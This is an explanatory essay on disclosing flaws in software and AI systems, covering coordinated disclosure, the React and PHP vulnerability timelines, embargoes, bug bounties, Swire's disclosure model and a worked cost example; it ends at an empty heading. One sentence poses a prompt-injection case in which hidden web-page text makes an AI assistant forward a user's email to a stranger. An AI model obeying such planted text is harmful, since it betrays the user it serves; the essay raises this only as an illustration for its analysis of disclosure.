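# Disclosing flaws in AI systems: why knowledge of a weakness is only partly a public good

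## What is a flaw, and how does software security disclose one?

Flaw disclosure means telling people about a fault in a computer system, whether those who can fix it, those it endangers, or both. People in software security have argued about how to do this since the late 1980s. Most of the field now follows a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public later, once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Researchers and AI companies are still working out how much of this routine applies to flaws in AI systems. Disclosure is hard in both fields because the knowledge that lets a developer repair a system also lets an attacker break into it.

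In November 2025 Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, found a flaw in React, a free code library that a great many websites use. The flaw let a stranger without an account run their own code on a server by sending it one malicious request. Davidson could keep quiet, tell React's developers privately, publish the details, or sell them. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) puts the price of a new vulnerability at six figures or more, from both legal and illegal buyers.

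He reported the flaw to the developers on 29 November, and they released a fix and a public warning on 3 December, according to React's timeline (2025). *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls telling the developers first limited disclosure. The usual form of limited disclosure is coordinated disclosure. Publishing all the details immediately is full disclosure, and keeping the flaw secret is non-disclosure. Selling the flaw can lead to limited disclosure or non-disclosure, depending on what the buyer wants it for.

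### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

The vocabulary comes from several professions and is not entirely consistent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system for reporting problems with AI, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. A flaw is a behaviour or condition of a system that breaks a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is unwritten and nobody intends harm. An incident is a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The glossary defines both "hazard", the safety engineers' term, and "vulnerability", the security professionals' term, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

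Everyday usage blurs a distinction that matters for disclosure. Silfversten and colleagues reserve "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit. This narrower sense is more useful because secrecy only makes sense against an attacker. Suppose a medical chatbot gets doses wrong whenever the user writes in Welsh. That is a flaw, which a safety engineer would call a hazard, and an incident occurs when a patient takes the wrong dose. No attacker is involved, so an early public warning would not harm patients. Now suppose that text hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's email to a stranger. That is a vulnerability, and an early public warning would also inform people who want to steal the email.

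Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw a little differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Their definition depends on what the developer wrote down about the model's purpose, so they also want developers to document intent and scope in more detail. Longpre and colleagues avoid that dependence by counting violations of implicit policies as flaws, but a developer and a finder can then disagree about what the implicit policy was.

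Economists classify goods by two properties that matter for disclosure. A good is rival when one party's use or possession of it leaves less of its value for another. A sandwich is rival, but a weather forecast is not, because a million people can read it without using it up. A good is excludable when someone can keep people from using it. A cinema screening is excludable because the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but nobody can stop a passer-by from seeing by the light of a street lamp. Goods that are neither rival nor excludable are public goods. Zrahia classes vulnerabilities as non-rival because several parties can use the same one at once. This is clearly true of knowledge of a flaw, since Davidson knew no less about the flaw in React after he told its developers. It is less certain that the knowledge keeps its value when shared, because a flaw is worth much less to someone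 hoping to exploit it once the developer has repaired it.

### How coordinated disclosure arose

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers across the early internet. The administrators fighting it had no common place to send what they learned. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency funded one, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff received vulnerability reports in confidence, passed them to the vendor (whoever makes or supplies the product) and published an advisory when a fix was ready.

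Vendors had no deadline, though. Some took months or years to fix a flaw, while their customers kept running software that other people knew was unsafe. During the 1990s, a growing number of finders lost patience and began posting full details, often with a working exploit, on public mailing lists. The best known was Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Vendors complained that this gave criminals the means to attack, and the finders answered that nothing else got flaws fixed.

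By the end of the decade, the same flaw might have one name in a vendor's bulletin and a different one in each scanning tool. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a single number. Cattell and colleagues describe the system that has since developed around CVE, with standard names for products, a list of types of weakness, and a severity score. MITRE now also authorises other organisations to number the flaws in their own products or field, and steps in when there is a dispute.

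A compromise between confidential reporting and the mailing lists took shape around 2000. A finder would tell the vendor first, keep quiet for a limited time, and then publish whether or not the vendor had acted. This gave the vendor time to fix the flaw before it became public, and the threat of publication gave it a reason to do so. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote one of the first such policies. Vendors liked to call the practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that other ways of disclosing were irresponsible. The term "coordinated disclosure" has largely replaced it.

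Two international standards followed. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how a vendor investigates and repairs a flaw internally, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. Governments have since made parts of the practice compulsory. Cattell and colleagues list US civilian agencies, medical device makers and, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, software manufacturers among those who must now have a disclosure process.

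### One vulnerability from discovery to repair

The React flaw went through the process in four days, too quickly to illustrate it well. In 2026, a vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, took ten weeks from report to fix. The process went wrong near the end, and PHP's maintainers have described the steps in unusual detail.

*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes a discovery in two stages. In 2024 a developer repairing a different problem, which outside auditors had reported, noticed that PHP could mishandle its own memory if a request used up its allowance at exactly the wrong moment. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but nobody found a way, so a handful of people knew that the flaw existed without knowing how to exploit it. They developed several possible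 fixes. One might have broken older programs, another might have given attackers a new way to take servers down, and another would have forced changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action. That is slightly unfair, since the team had developed several fixes, but none reached users.

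On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software, reported a way to use the old memory problem to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and a third firm, Wiz, reported another line of attack on 24 August. The finders and PHP's security team now knew both the flaw and how to exploit it, and nobody else was supposed to. Finders submit such reports through a private form. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) asks them not to open a public ticket, even to chase a slow reply, because that "tells everyone about the bug before there's a fix".

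The vendor then has to find out whether the report is true. According to Daubois, a member of the team reads it, tries to reproduce the problem on the sort of PHP that people really run, and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Most reports fail. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports because they were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced, or didn't describe vulnerabilities. AI tools have made reports easier to write, and the team uses AI to sort them, though a person makes every decision. Confirming a report tells few new people about the flaw, but it makes those who already know more certain that the flaw is real, since the vendor previously had only a stranger's word.

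The flaw then gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account or some action by the victim, and how much they could read, alter or shut down. The React flaw scored 10.0. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the PHP flaw scored 9.2, as did a second, related flaw that the team fixed alongside it. The score measures how easy and how damaging an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one. It also depends partly on the finder's account of the impact, which Daubois says is the part that reporters most often gloss over.

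A vulnerability needs a CVE number before its advisory comes out. PHP's developers have assigned their own numbers since 2019, so they have not had to wait for an outside body or tell one about the flaw in advance. The number contains no technical details, but anyone who sees it before publication learns that an advisory is coming.

The team had failed for most of two years to write the fix. Once there were working attacks, the Foundation's security staff put the fix ahead of everything else and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Releasing a fix for open-source software also discloses the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. The developers therefore write the fix in private and try to release it everywhere at the same time.

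That requires bringing in those who distribute PHP, such as hosting companies and the makers of operating systems. They need the fix before the flaw becomes public, or their customers will read about it with nothing to install. During this period of secrecy, called an embargo, the number of vendors who had been told grew to nearly 100. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, attributed the secrecy to how quickly AI models can now turn a new flaw into an exploit.

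On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. A forum user later admitted accidentally breaking the embargo, unaware of the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day and announced the hour of the release, but not what it would fix. The public could now tell that PHP had two critical vulnerabilities, but only people inside the embargo knew what they were.

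The advisory went out on 21 October with four new versions of PHP. An advisory describes the flaw, who it affects and how to update. Once it is published, attackers and defenders have the same information.

The outcome then depends on people who may never have heard of the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attack attempts to 17 October and mass activity to shortly after the patch release, when many servers still ran outdated versions. Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) judged by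 the end of the month that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

React's users fared worse. Its developers had held back the technical details to give people time to update, but Davidson (2025) noted in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that a working public exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement. The flaw's entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, records its use in ransomware campaigns and a US government patching deadline of 12 December, nine days after the fix came out.

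### When many vendors share the flaw

In both cases, one team owned the faulty code. React's developers wrote a single fix, and the six frameworks and build tools that included React's packages only needed to pass it on. The developers also had time to arrange temporary protections with several hosting companies before they disclosed the flaw.

Disclosure is harder to coordinate when each vendor has to build its own repair. Meltdown and Spectre, made public at the start of 2018, were weaknesses in processor design that affected nearly all modern computer chips. Makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services each had to provide part of the solution. Three teams had found the problem independently, so the finders had to be coordinated too. Silfversten and colleagues use the episode to show how complicated disclosure among many vendors becomes. They also found that the cost to manufacturers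 came from the repairs and not from attacks, which is some evidence that the coordination worked.

Coordinating disclosure is hard because vendors finish their fixes at different times. The first to release a fix protects its own customers but exposes everyone else's, because the fix reveals the flaw. If they all wait for the slowest, the faster vendors leave their customers unprotected while more and more people learn about the flaw. An embargo is an agreement to wait despite this risk. Little can be done to enforce it, except to exclude whoever breaks it from the next one.

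Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software packages, broke the PHP embargo by publishing fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, about six hours before everyone else. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, described both sides of the dispute. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, justified the decision by saying that the news was already leaking, that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the claim about confirmed attacks was false. He said people had been probing for the flaw, but nobody had reported a successful attack. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone.

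Barnes sides with Adermann. He argues that someone is always probing, so if probing were enough to end an embargo, there could be no embargoes. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Lorenc's third reason. Lorenc says Chainguard found the flaw in one night with a basic prompt to an AI model. If a company can do that, so can a criminal, and the embargo was protecting people less than its members supposed. But Chainguard had heard from one of the original researchers that day that something was coming in PHP, which must have narrowed the search a good deal. The timing counts most against the decision. Six hours is a small gain for the people who could install Chainguard's versions, and distributors who together had far more users were still packaging theirs. PHP's announcement had allowed for an early release if attacks began, but it reserved that decision for the PHP team.

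A coordinator can take much of this work off the finder and the vendors. CERT/CC is still the best known, and Finland and Japan have their own. Someone who has found one flaw in forty products can report it once. The coordinator works out who is affected, passes the report on in confidence, proposes a common disclosure date, follows up with slow vendors and publishes an advisory. A finder can also turn to a coordinator when a vendor does not reply. Coordinators cannot order anyone to fix anything, and their main leverage is that they will eventually publish. In Longpre and colleagues' survey of places to report AI problems, AI developers' forms cover only their own systems, whereas CERT/CC accepts vulnerability reports about anyone's.

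### Bug bounties and other buyers

Davidson sent his report through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws. React began at Meta, whose security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day. Many companies run bug bounties, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts programmes for many firms. Zrahia compares the platforms to a tournament, since only the first person to report a given flaw gets paid. This gives finders a reason to report quickly, because someone else may claim the reward if they wait.

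Silfversten and colleagues carefully distinguish a bounty from a disclosure policy, two things people often confuse. A disclosure policy provides a standing channel for anyone who has come across a problem to report it. A bounty invites people to look for problems in return for a reward, usually in a part of the company's systems that the company has marked out in advance. They see the bounty as an addition to the policy, never a replacement. A finder whose discovery falls outside the bounty's limits still needs somewhere to send it.

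Bounty programs also compete with other buyers for vulnerabilities. Zrahia divides the trade into white, grey and black markets. On the white market, buyers and sellers know who they are dealing with, and the vendor gets to fix the flaw. The grey market is legal but anonymous, and flaws sold there may be used in attacks; brokers who deal in unpatched flaws sell mainly to government agencies. Black-market buyers are criminals. A flaw loses all its white-market value once the patch is public, but an exploit keeps some black-market value as long as there are unpatched machines.

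A black-market buyer does not get exclusive use of the secret, either. Silfversten and colleagues point out that the seller can sell the same flaw to another customer, and they call such goods non-excludable for that reason. Many finders still report flaws, even though criminals sometimes pay more than vendors do. The same study concludes that finders act mainly on internal motives, and that money and outside considerations, such as the risk of legal trouble, are secondary.

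### Telling everyone, or telling no one

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and both of the positions it lies between still have defenders.

The best argument for full disclosure is that a flaw endangers users, while the vendor decides how quickly to fix it and bears only part of the damage if it is slow. A private report leaves the vendor in charge of the timetable. Publication makes delay embarrassing and gives users facts they can act on even without a patch, if only by switching the system off, as the owners of hundreds of PHP sites did. PHP's own history partly supports this argument. The security team had known about the memory problem since 2024, but it was fixed only after someone proved it could be exploited. That proof arrived privately, however, so the case shows the value of pressure more than of publicity.

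Making a flaw public does not guarantee a quick fix. Two days after the October release, another PHP flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server became public. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that the fix was still on its way. The flaw was therefore public for close to four weeks without an official fix. That is less than the ten weeks the embargoed fix took, but the two flaws may not have been equally difficult to repair.

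People who favour secrecy argue that large programs contain so many flaws that two people searching separately will seldom find the same one. If the finder keeps quiet, they say, the flaw will probably do no harm for years. Announcing it informs every attacker at once, while a patch protects only those who install it. Silfversten and colleagues cite figures from the research organisation RAND on zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no public fix. The median rate at which someone else found the same vulnerability was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year and 40% over 14 years. RAND also found that writing an exploit for a known zero-day took a median of 22 days. On those numbers, publishing a flaw that has no fix replaces a risk of under 1% that someone else will find it within three months with a strong chance that attackers will have working exploits within a month.

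The argument works only if the flaw stays secret, and secrets leak. The US National Security Agency had kept EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for its own use. It became public in April 2017, and within weeks attackers had used it in the WannaCry ransomware, and later in NotPetya. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many machines did not have it.

The argument also depends on rediscovery staying rare. In August 2026 two parties reported the same root cause in PHP on the same day, and in October Chainguard found it again overnight. Neither case is a reliable measure of the rediscovery rate, because Calif was working inside OpenAI's programme, Chainguard had a tip, and flaws that make the news are not a random sample. Still, both cases are hard to reconcile with a rate of less than 1% in 90 days.

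## Why is knowledge of a flaw only partly non-rival?

Knowledge of a flaw is only partly non-rival because it matters who else has it, which isn't true of most knowledge. Supporters of publishing flaws and supporters of secrecy agree on this. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, gives the rules of arithmetic as an example of a pure public good, since one child learning to add doesn't make anyone else worse at it. An attacker who reads an advisory also takes no knowledge away from the person who wrote it, but the developer's customers become less safe. If all of those customers install the fix overnight, the attacker still knows about the flaw but has no system left to exploit.

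### Rivalry or external effect?

An economist could fairly object to calling this rivalry. Romer's *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* treats rivalry as a claim about production possibilities, meaning what people can make with the things they have. Excludability is separate and depends on the rules a society chooses. In Romer's example, someone who stole DuPont's secret process for making Lycra might have reduced the company's sales, but DuPont could still use the process.

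By that test, knowledge of a flaw is non-rival, as Zrahia says. Each party's gain from it depends on what the others do, but economists already call this an external effect, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. CORE Econ points out that all the problems of public goods and shared resources can be described as external effects. On this view, "partial rivalry" is a confusing new name for an external effect.

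The objection is right about the knowledge, but an attacker also needs a machine that still has the flaw, and repairs reduce the supply of those. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell* that people "confuse vulnerability information with the vulnerability itself". Similarly, any number of people can know how to catch cod. While they caught few, one boat's catch made no difference to the next, but once trawlers had thinned the stock, each catch left less for everyone else. Every repaired server likewise leaves one fewer for all the attackers who know the flaw. This effect goes further than DuPont's lost sales, because a stolen recipe still makes Lycra, but an exploit doesn't work on a repaired machine.

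"Partial rivalry" is shorthand for a pattern of external effects, and these effects make the usual advice about public goods fail here. Economists normally advise against excluding anyone from a non-rival good, since one more user costs nothing. If the good gets crowded, like a public swimming pool, an entrance fee can keep out people who would gain less from a swim than others would lose from the extra crowding. A fee would be a bad way to ration knowledge of a flaw, because criminals may be willing to pay the most. Whoever controls the knowledge has to consider who wants it and what they will do with it.

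Knowledge of a flaw is still partly non-rival. CORE Econ treats rivalry as a matter of degree that changes with circumstances. Two hosting companies can both read about a flaw and repair their servers without either losing anything. If no attacker could use the flaw, as with a chatbot that gets doses wrong in Welsh, there is no conflict, so the knowledge is an ordinary public good.

### Who loses when someone else learns

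Attackers have as much reason to fear defenders learning of a flaw as the reverse, because a fix removes much of an exploit's value. Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith at Harvard therefore argued, as eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reported, that attackers will tend to avoid a company known for sharing details of attacks, because one attempt there could make the same method useless everywhere else. Their prediction is based on incentives and assumes that attackers know which companies share.

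Attackers also make a technique less valuable to one another by using it. Only a few skilled people can profit from a new technique at first. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys*, the total damage grows once someone releases scripts that anyone can run, but the original attackers earn less because they have more competition. The most skilled may even prefer a fix, because it gets rid of their imitators.

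Defenders' interests can also conflict. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal note in *Network Security Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy* that an announcement that protects customers who update immediately can endanger those who update later, because it helps hackers work out the flaw.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's slogan that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the 2004 version of his model, which sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers, who may learn of a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, who may learn that they need to fix the weakness or how to fix it.

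| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A street map is in the public domain cell because both sides already have it. The position of a minefield is a military case, because the enemy would benefit from knowing it and the army would learn little from outsiders' comments. Advocates of open-source software think that publishing code lets outsiders repair it and gives attackers little that they couldn't have found out anyway. Neither slogan settles what to do in an information sharing case like the PHP flaw, where the vendors inside the embargo needed details that attackers could have used immediately.

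Much of Swire's reasoning about attackers comes from an example in an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), of a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against a first-time trespasser, but badly against one who has already jumped clear of it or whose friends have radioed its position. How long a secret defence lasts depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other. Swire combines these factors into a single measure, how close each attack is to a first attack, which the 2004 version calls "uniqueness". Secrecy helps the defender most when uniqueness is high.

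Computers usually offer very little of it. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has set traps on eleven. An intruder in a building with the same layout would face an 11 in 12 chance of injury on the first attempt. A hacker with spare copies of the program can try all twelve, lose eleven copies, and post the answer online. Attempts also take little effort, so attacks on computers are far more frequent than sieges of a walled city. Around 2001 the US military was counting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers each month.

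How much attackers learn from each attempt varies more than how many attempts they make. Someone who falls into a pit finds out about it, and so does anyone watching, but a burglar can walk past a hidden camera every night without learning it is there. Swire therefore thinks that surveillance should stay secret even where other defences should be open. Defenders can also regain the advantage they had against the first attack by moving the pits, which is roughly what people do when they change a password. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack liked the paper but thought that judging what attackers learn is harder than Swire believed. A defender who underestimates what attackers have learned will keep relying on a secret they have already worked out.

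The benefits of openness also tend to be larger for software than for fortresses. Complex programs have many bugs, and the people best able to find them often work elsewhere. Companies that connect their systems to someone else's want to know what they are trusting. The fix also has to reach everyone who needs it. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to act, but a software company may have millions of customers whom it cannot order to do anything, and it cannot warn them all without attackers hearing. Swire doubted that Microsoft could tell even its "authorized service representatives" about a flaw in its email program without a leak. The PHP embargo leaked even though it had far fewer members.

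Swire still did not favour publishing everything at once. If defenders can't repair a flaw, disclosing it informs attackers without helping defenders. Swire's interviews with security experts also suggested that knowledge often spread slowly among attackers, many of whom followed step-by-step scripts and got stuck if a step failed. This gave developers time to write a fix before announcing the flaw.

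### Do attackers already know?

If attackers already know about a flaw, announcing it can only help defenders. Swire saw that advocates of openness were assuming attackers already knew, and compared this assumption to the theory that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows. Programmers had told Swire that finding new flaws took considerable skill and work, which makes it unlikely that attackers know them all. Shostack replied that attackers only need to know enough to get in. Swire accepted that if this was true, there was less reason to keep flaws secret.

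*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, examines whether to open a whole system to inspection and shows what must be true for openness to favour neither side. Suppose a large program has had *t* hours of random testing, and people have fixed each bug as they found it. Its chance of failing the next test is then about *K*/*t*, where *K* reflects the initial quality of the code. If the code is now hidden, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find, an attacker's chance of success falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also had to work without the code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours would have with it, which raises the attacker's chance by a factor of λ. The two effects cancel, and the attacker's chance is *K*/*t* again.

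Anderson was interested in how reality departs from this. The proof assumes that defenders fix bugs as soon as they find them, yet most attacks on networks at the time used flaws that already had a patch. It also assumes that bugs are independent, so finding one doesn't help anyone find the next. But the processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years when researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000. People then found many more, and the technology soon offered little protection. Publishing one flaw can show attackers where to look for others, so it may do more harm than that flaw alone would.

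### Swire's critics

Swire posted the 2004 paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, where Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity called it "academic fluff" (Aitel, 2004, *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*). Aitel argued that comparisons with the physical world fail because information behaves differently from objects. You would notice if someone stole your chair, but you might never find out that someone had hacked you. This is again the difference between rival and non-rival goods, and it exposes a weakness in the model. Stealing information leaves the owner's copy in place, so defenders have to guess what attackers know.

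Swire (2004), in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, asked whether the fact that people can copy information but not chairs "changes everything" about security. Swire said the important differences were the number of attacks, the learning and the communication, and that some physical conflicts share these features. Barry Fitzgerald, whose message Swire reproduced, thought the contrast between soldiers and programmers was exaggerated. The free-software movement asks people to share the code of programs they distribute, but someone who writes a program for private use can keep it secret.

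Aitel's second reply (2004), *Security & Obscurity: First-time attacks and lawyer jokes*, made a better argument. "Attack" can mean breaking into someone's live system or studying a program for weaknesses. A researcher usually studies a program on a machine they control completely, and can rewind it to an earlier state whenever it freezes. The eleven traps are therefore useless even against someone with a single copy. Swire took this as agreement, since it meant that attackers could try as often as they liked. Aitel rejected this reading, and complained that the paper never defined "effective" and made untestable claims.

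Swire's conclusion about packaged software still holds despite this criticism, and is if anything stronger. But Aitel's distinction between attacking your own copy and attacking another company's server is more useful than counting attacks. An attacker with their own copy can practise in private for months, while one who has to probe a company's server leaves traces, and the company can block them. In 2004, Aitel considered web applications one of the few cases of the second kind. The same difference now separates an AI model that anyone can download from one that runs only on its developer's servers. The complaint about testing is also fair, because Swire's model ranks things as high or low and gives no way to measure them.

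Farber (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, passed on a short reply from David Byrden to another mailing list. Swire had written in his abstract that disclosure could not both help and hurt security. Byrden replied that this treats disclosure as if it had to include every detail, whereas its supporters recommend publishing the method a code uses but not the keys. Swire had already exempted keys and passwords, but the general point still matters because someone reporting a flaw can disclose parts of it that belong in different cells of the matrix.

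*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes degrees of disclosure in AI research. A team can publish the basic idea, detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool. Each step helps people with less skill, whether they mean to attack or defend. Software researchers also choose how much to reveal. Richard Smith, a privacy expert whom Swire interviewed, described flaws in enough detail for professionals to understand the problem but not enough for most hackers to copy the attack.

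### A worked example

In this invented example, a flaw affects 1,000 deployers, the companies and public bodies that run a system. If someone publishes the flaw, 20% of the deployers who don't yet have a fix act on the warning, and each avoids 1 unit of harm. Developers of other systems learn from the flaw and gain 100 units between them. Attackers who learn of it from the publication cause 500 units of loss if nobody has a fix, and proportionally less as more deployers get the fix.

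| When someone publishes | Deployers save | Other developers gain | Attackers cause | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before there is a fix | 200 | 100 | −500 | −200 |
| After 90% have the fix | 20 | 100 | −50 | +70 |
| At once, if nobody can exploit the flaw | 200 | 100 | 0 | +300 |

The net figures include only what publication adds, not the benefit of the fix itself or any harm that deployers suffer while waiting for it. In these figures, deployers who act on the warning are still exposed to the new attackers. If acting also protected them from those attackers, the loss in the first row would fall to 400 and the net to −100, so publishing before a fix would still do harm.

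With these numbers, the best time to publish depends on how far the fix has spread. If *f* is the share of deployers who have the fix, the net effect of publishing is 100 − 300(1 − *f*), which is zero when two-thirds of them have it. Shevlane and Dafoe stress that fixes for some problems never spread that far. In 2003 a researcher showed how to use one ordinary key to work out a large building's master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Where *f* stays near zero, waiting for a fix doesn't make publication any safer.

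The result can change even without a fix. If deployers can protect themselves by switching off one feature, more of them may act on a warning, and if more than 40% do, the savings and the other developers' gains outweigh the attacks. The same is true if attackers responsible for more than 40% of the possible loss already know about the flaw, because publication doesn't cause their attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The attackers who matter most are those who can use a flaw but can't find one, and their number depends on how much detail the publication contains. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that somebody else would soon have published anyway, because if everyone reasoned like that, everyone would publish. They ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

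Deciding when to publish is much simpler for a flaw that nobody can exploit. Waiting until 90% of deployers have the fix would cut the gain from publication from 300 to 120, and deployers who could have acted on an early warning would suffer the harm in the meantime.

Without the 100 units that go to other developers, publication in this example never produces a gain while an attacker can use the flaw, however far the fix has spread. But the developer whose system has the flaw may not count those units. Once 90% of its customers have the fix, publication saves the rest 20 units and exposes them to 50 units of attacks. Its own customers therefore lose 30 units, although the net effect on everyone is a gain of 70. Swire made a similar point about software makers who ignore what openness is worth to other people. A later paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security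 and Competitive Reasons*, separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its competitive ones. A developer can sincerely say that publication would endanger its customers and also be glad not to help its rivals.

### How long can anyone keep the knowledge to themselves?

The example assumes that someone can choose when to publish, which is true only while the knowledge is excludable. For a flaw, this depends almost entirely on people keeping quiet. In an 1813 letter quoted in IPPT's *Public goods*, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a person can keep an idea exclusive only by not telling anyone. Once they tell someone, "it forces itself into the possession of every one". Patents partly solve this problem for inventions, because the owner can publish the idea and still sue people who use it. A similar ban on using a published flaw would add very little, because criminals who use it are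 already breaking the law.

Courts can instead try to stop people from talking, but this may draw attention to the secret. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash machines that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The three had published their attacks in the days before the hearing because they expected the order. People downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

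An embargo makes the knowledge what economists call a club good, which members can share without using it up while outsiders are excluded. Sending the details to one more vendor takes nothing away from the others, but it adds one more person who might forward an email to the wrong address. If each of 100 members independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why an embargo is more likely to fail as it includes more members.

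Even if every member keeps their word, the secret ends when someone else finds the same flaw. RAND's low rediscovery rates come from a private collection of undisclosed exploits that people had found before AI models could do much of the work. Schneier now describes models from several companies, as well as open-source ones, as very good at finding and exploiting flaws, for attackers and defenders alike. A fix also reveals the flaw it repairs. PentesterLab (2026) describes how software maintainers used to hide a security fix among thousands of lines of unrelated changes, which worked fairly well because human attackers got tired of reading them. AI models can read the same changes much faster, so defenders have less time to install the fix.

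Each leak or rediscovery also changes the net effect of publishing in the worked example. If nobody outside the embargo knows about the flaw, publishing before there is a fix does 200 units of net harm. If attackers who could cause half of the loss have already learned of it some other way, publishing causes only 250 units of loss and does 50 units of net good. The developer may have no way of knowing that these attackers have found out.

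## Does publishing a flaw bring more attacks or faster fixes?

Publishing a flaw probably does both. The worked example used invented numbers for the attacks that publication causes, but economists and security researchers have been trying to measure those attacks since the early 2000s. Vendors seem to write patches sooner when a flaw is public, and attackers seem to start sooner too. Nobody has shown which effect matters more, partly because counting attempted attacks is much easier than finding out what damage they did. The most careful studies also use data from 2001 to 2011, when people wrote exploits by hand and fewer programs updated themselves.

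### How vendors respond to publicity

The main study of patching speed is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how long vendors took to patch public and private flaws. They estimated that disclosure multiplies the chance of a patch appearing on any given day by nearly two and a half. If a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a given flaw, half of its flaws will still be unpatched after about ten weeks. At 2.5% a day, that time falls to about four weeks.

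In the raw data, however, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones, according to Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), which plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that the four researchers had shared. This is probably because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Privately reported flaws could therefore get quick patches even if privacy made vendors slower.

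The blog post tried to correct for this with a Cox model, which estimates how the daily chance of a patch depends on the features of a flaw. It concluded that patches take 35% longer when disclosure is private, but that looks like a misreading. The model's average effect for private disclosure is positive, which in a Cox model normally means that the patch comes sooner. The effect for severity is also positive, which fits this reading because, according to the post, vendors deal with severe flaws first. Read in the usual way, the model's results match the raw figures and conflict with the 2010 study. According to the post, the model also fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence against the study. But it does show how much the answer depends on correcting properly for the kinds of flaws that people choose to publish.

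### What attackers do after publication

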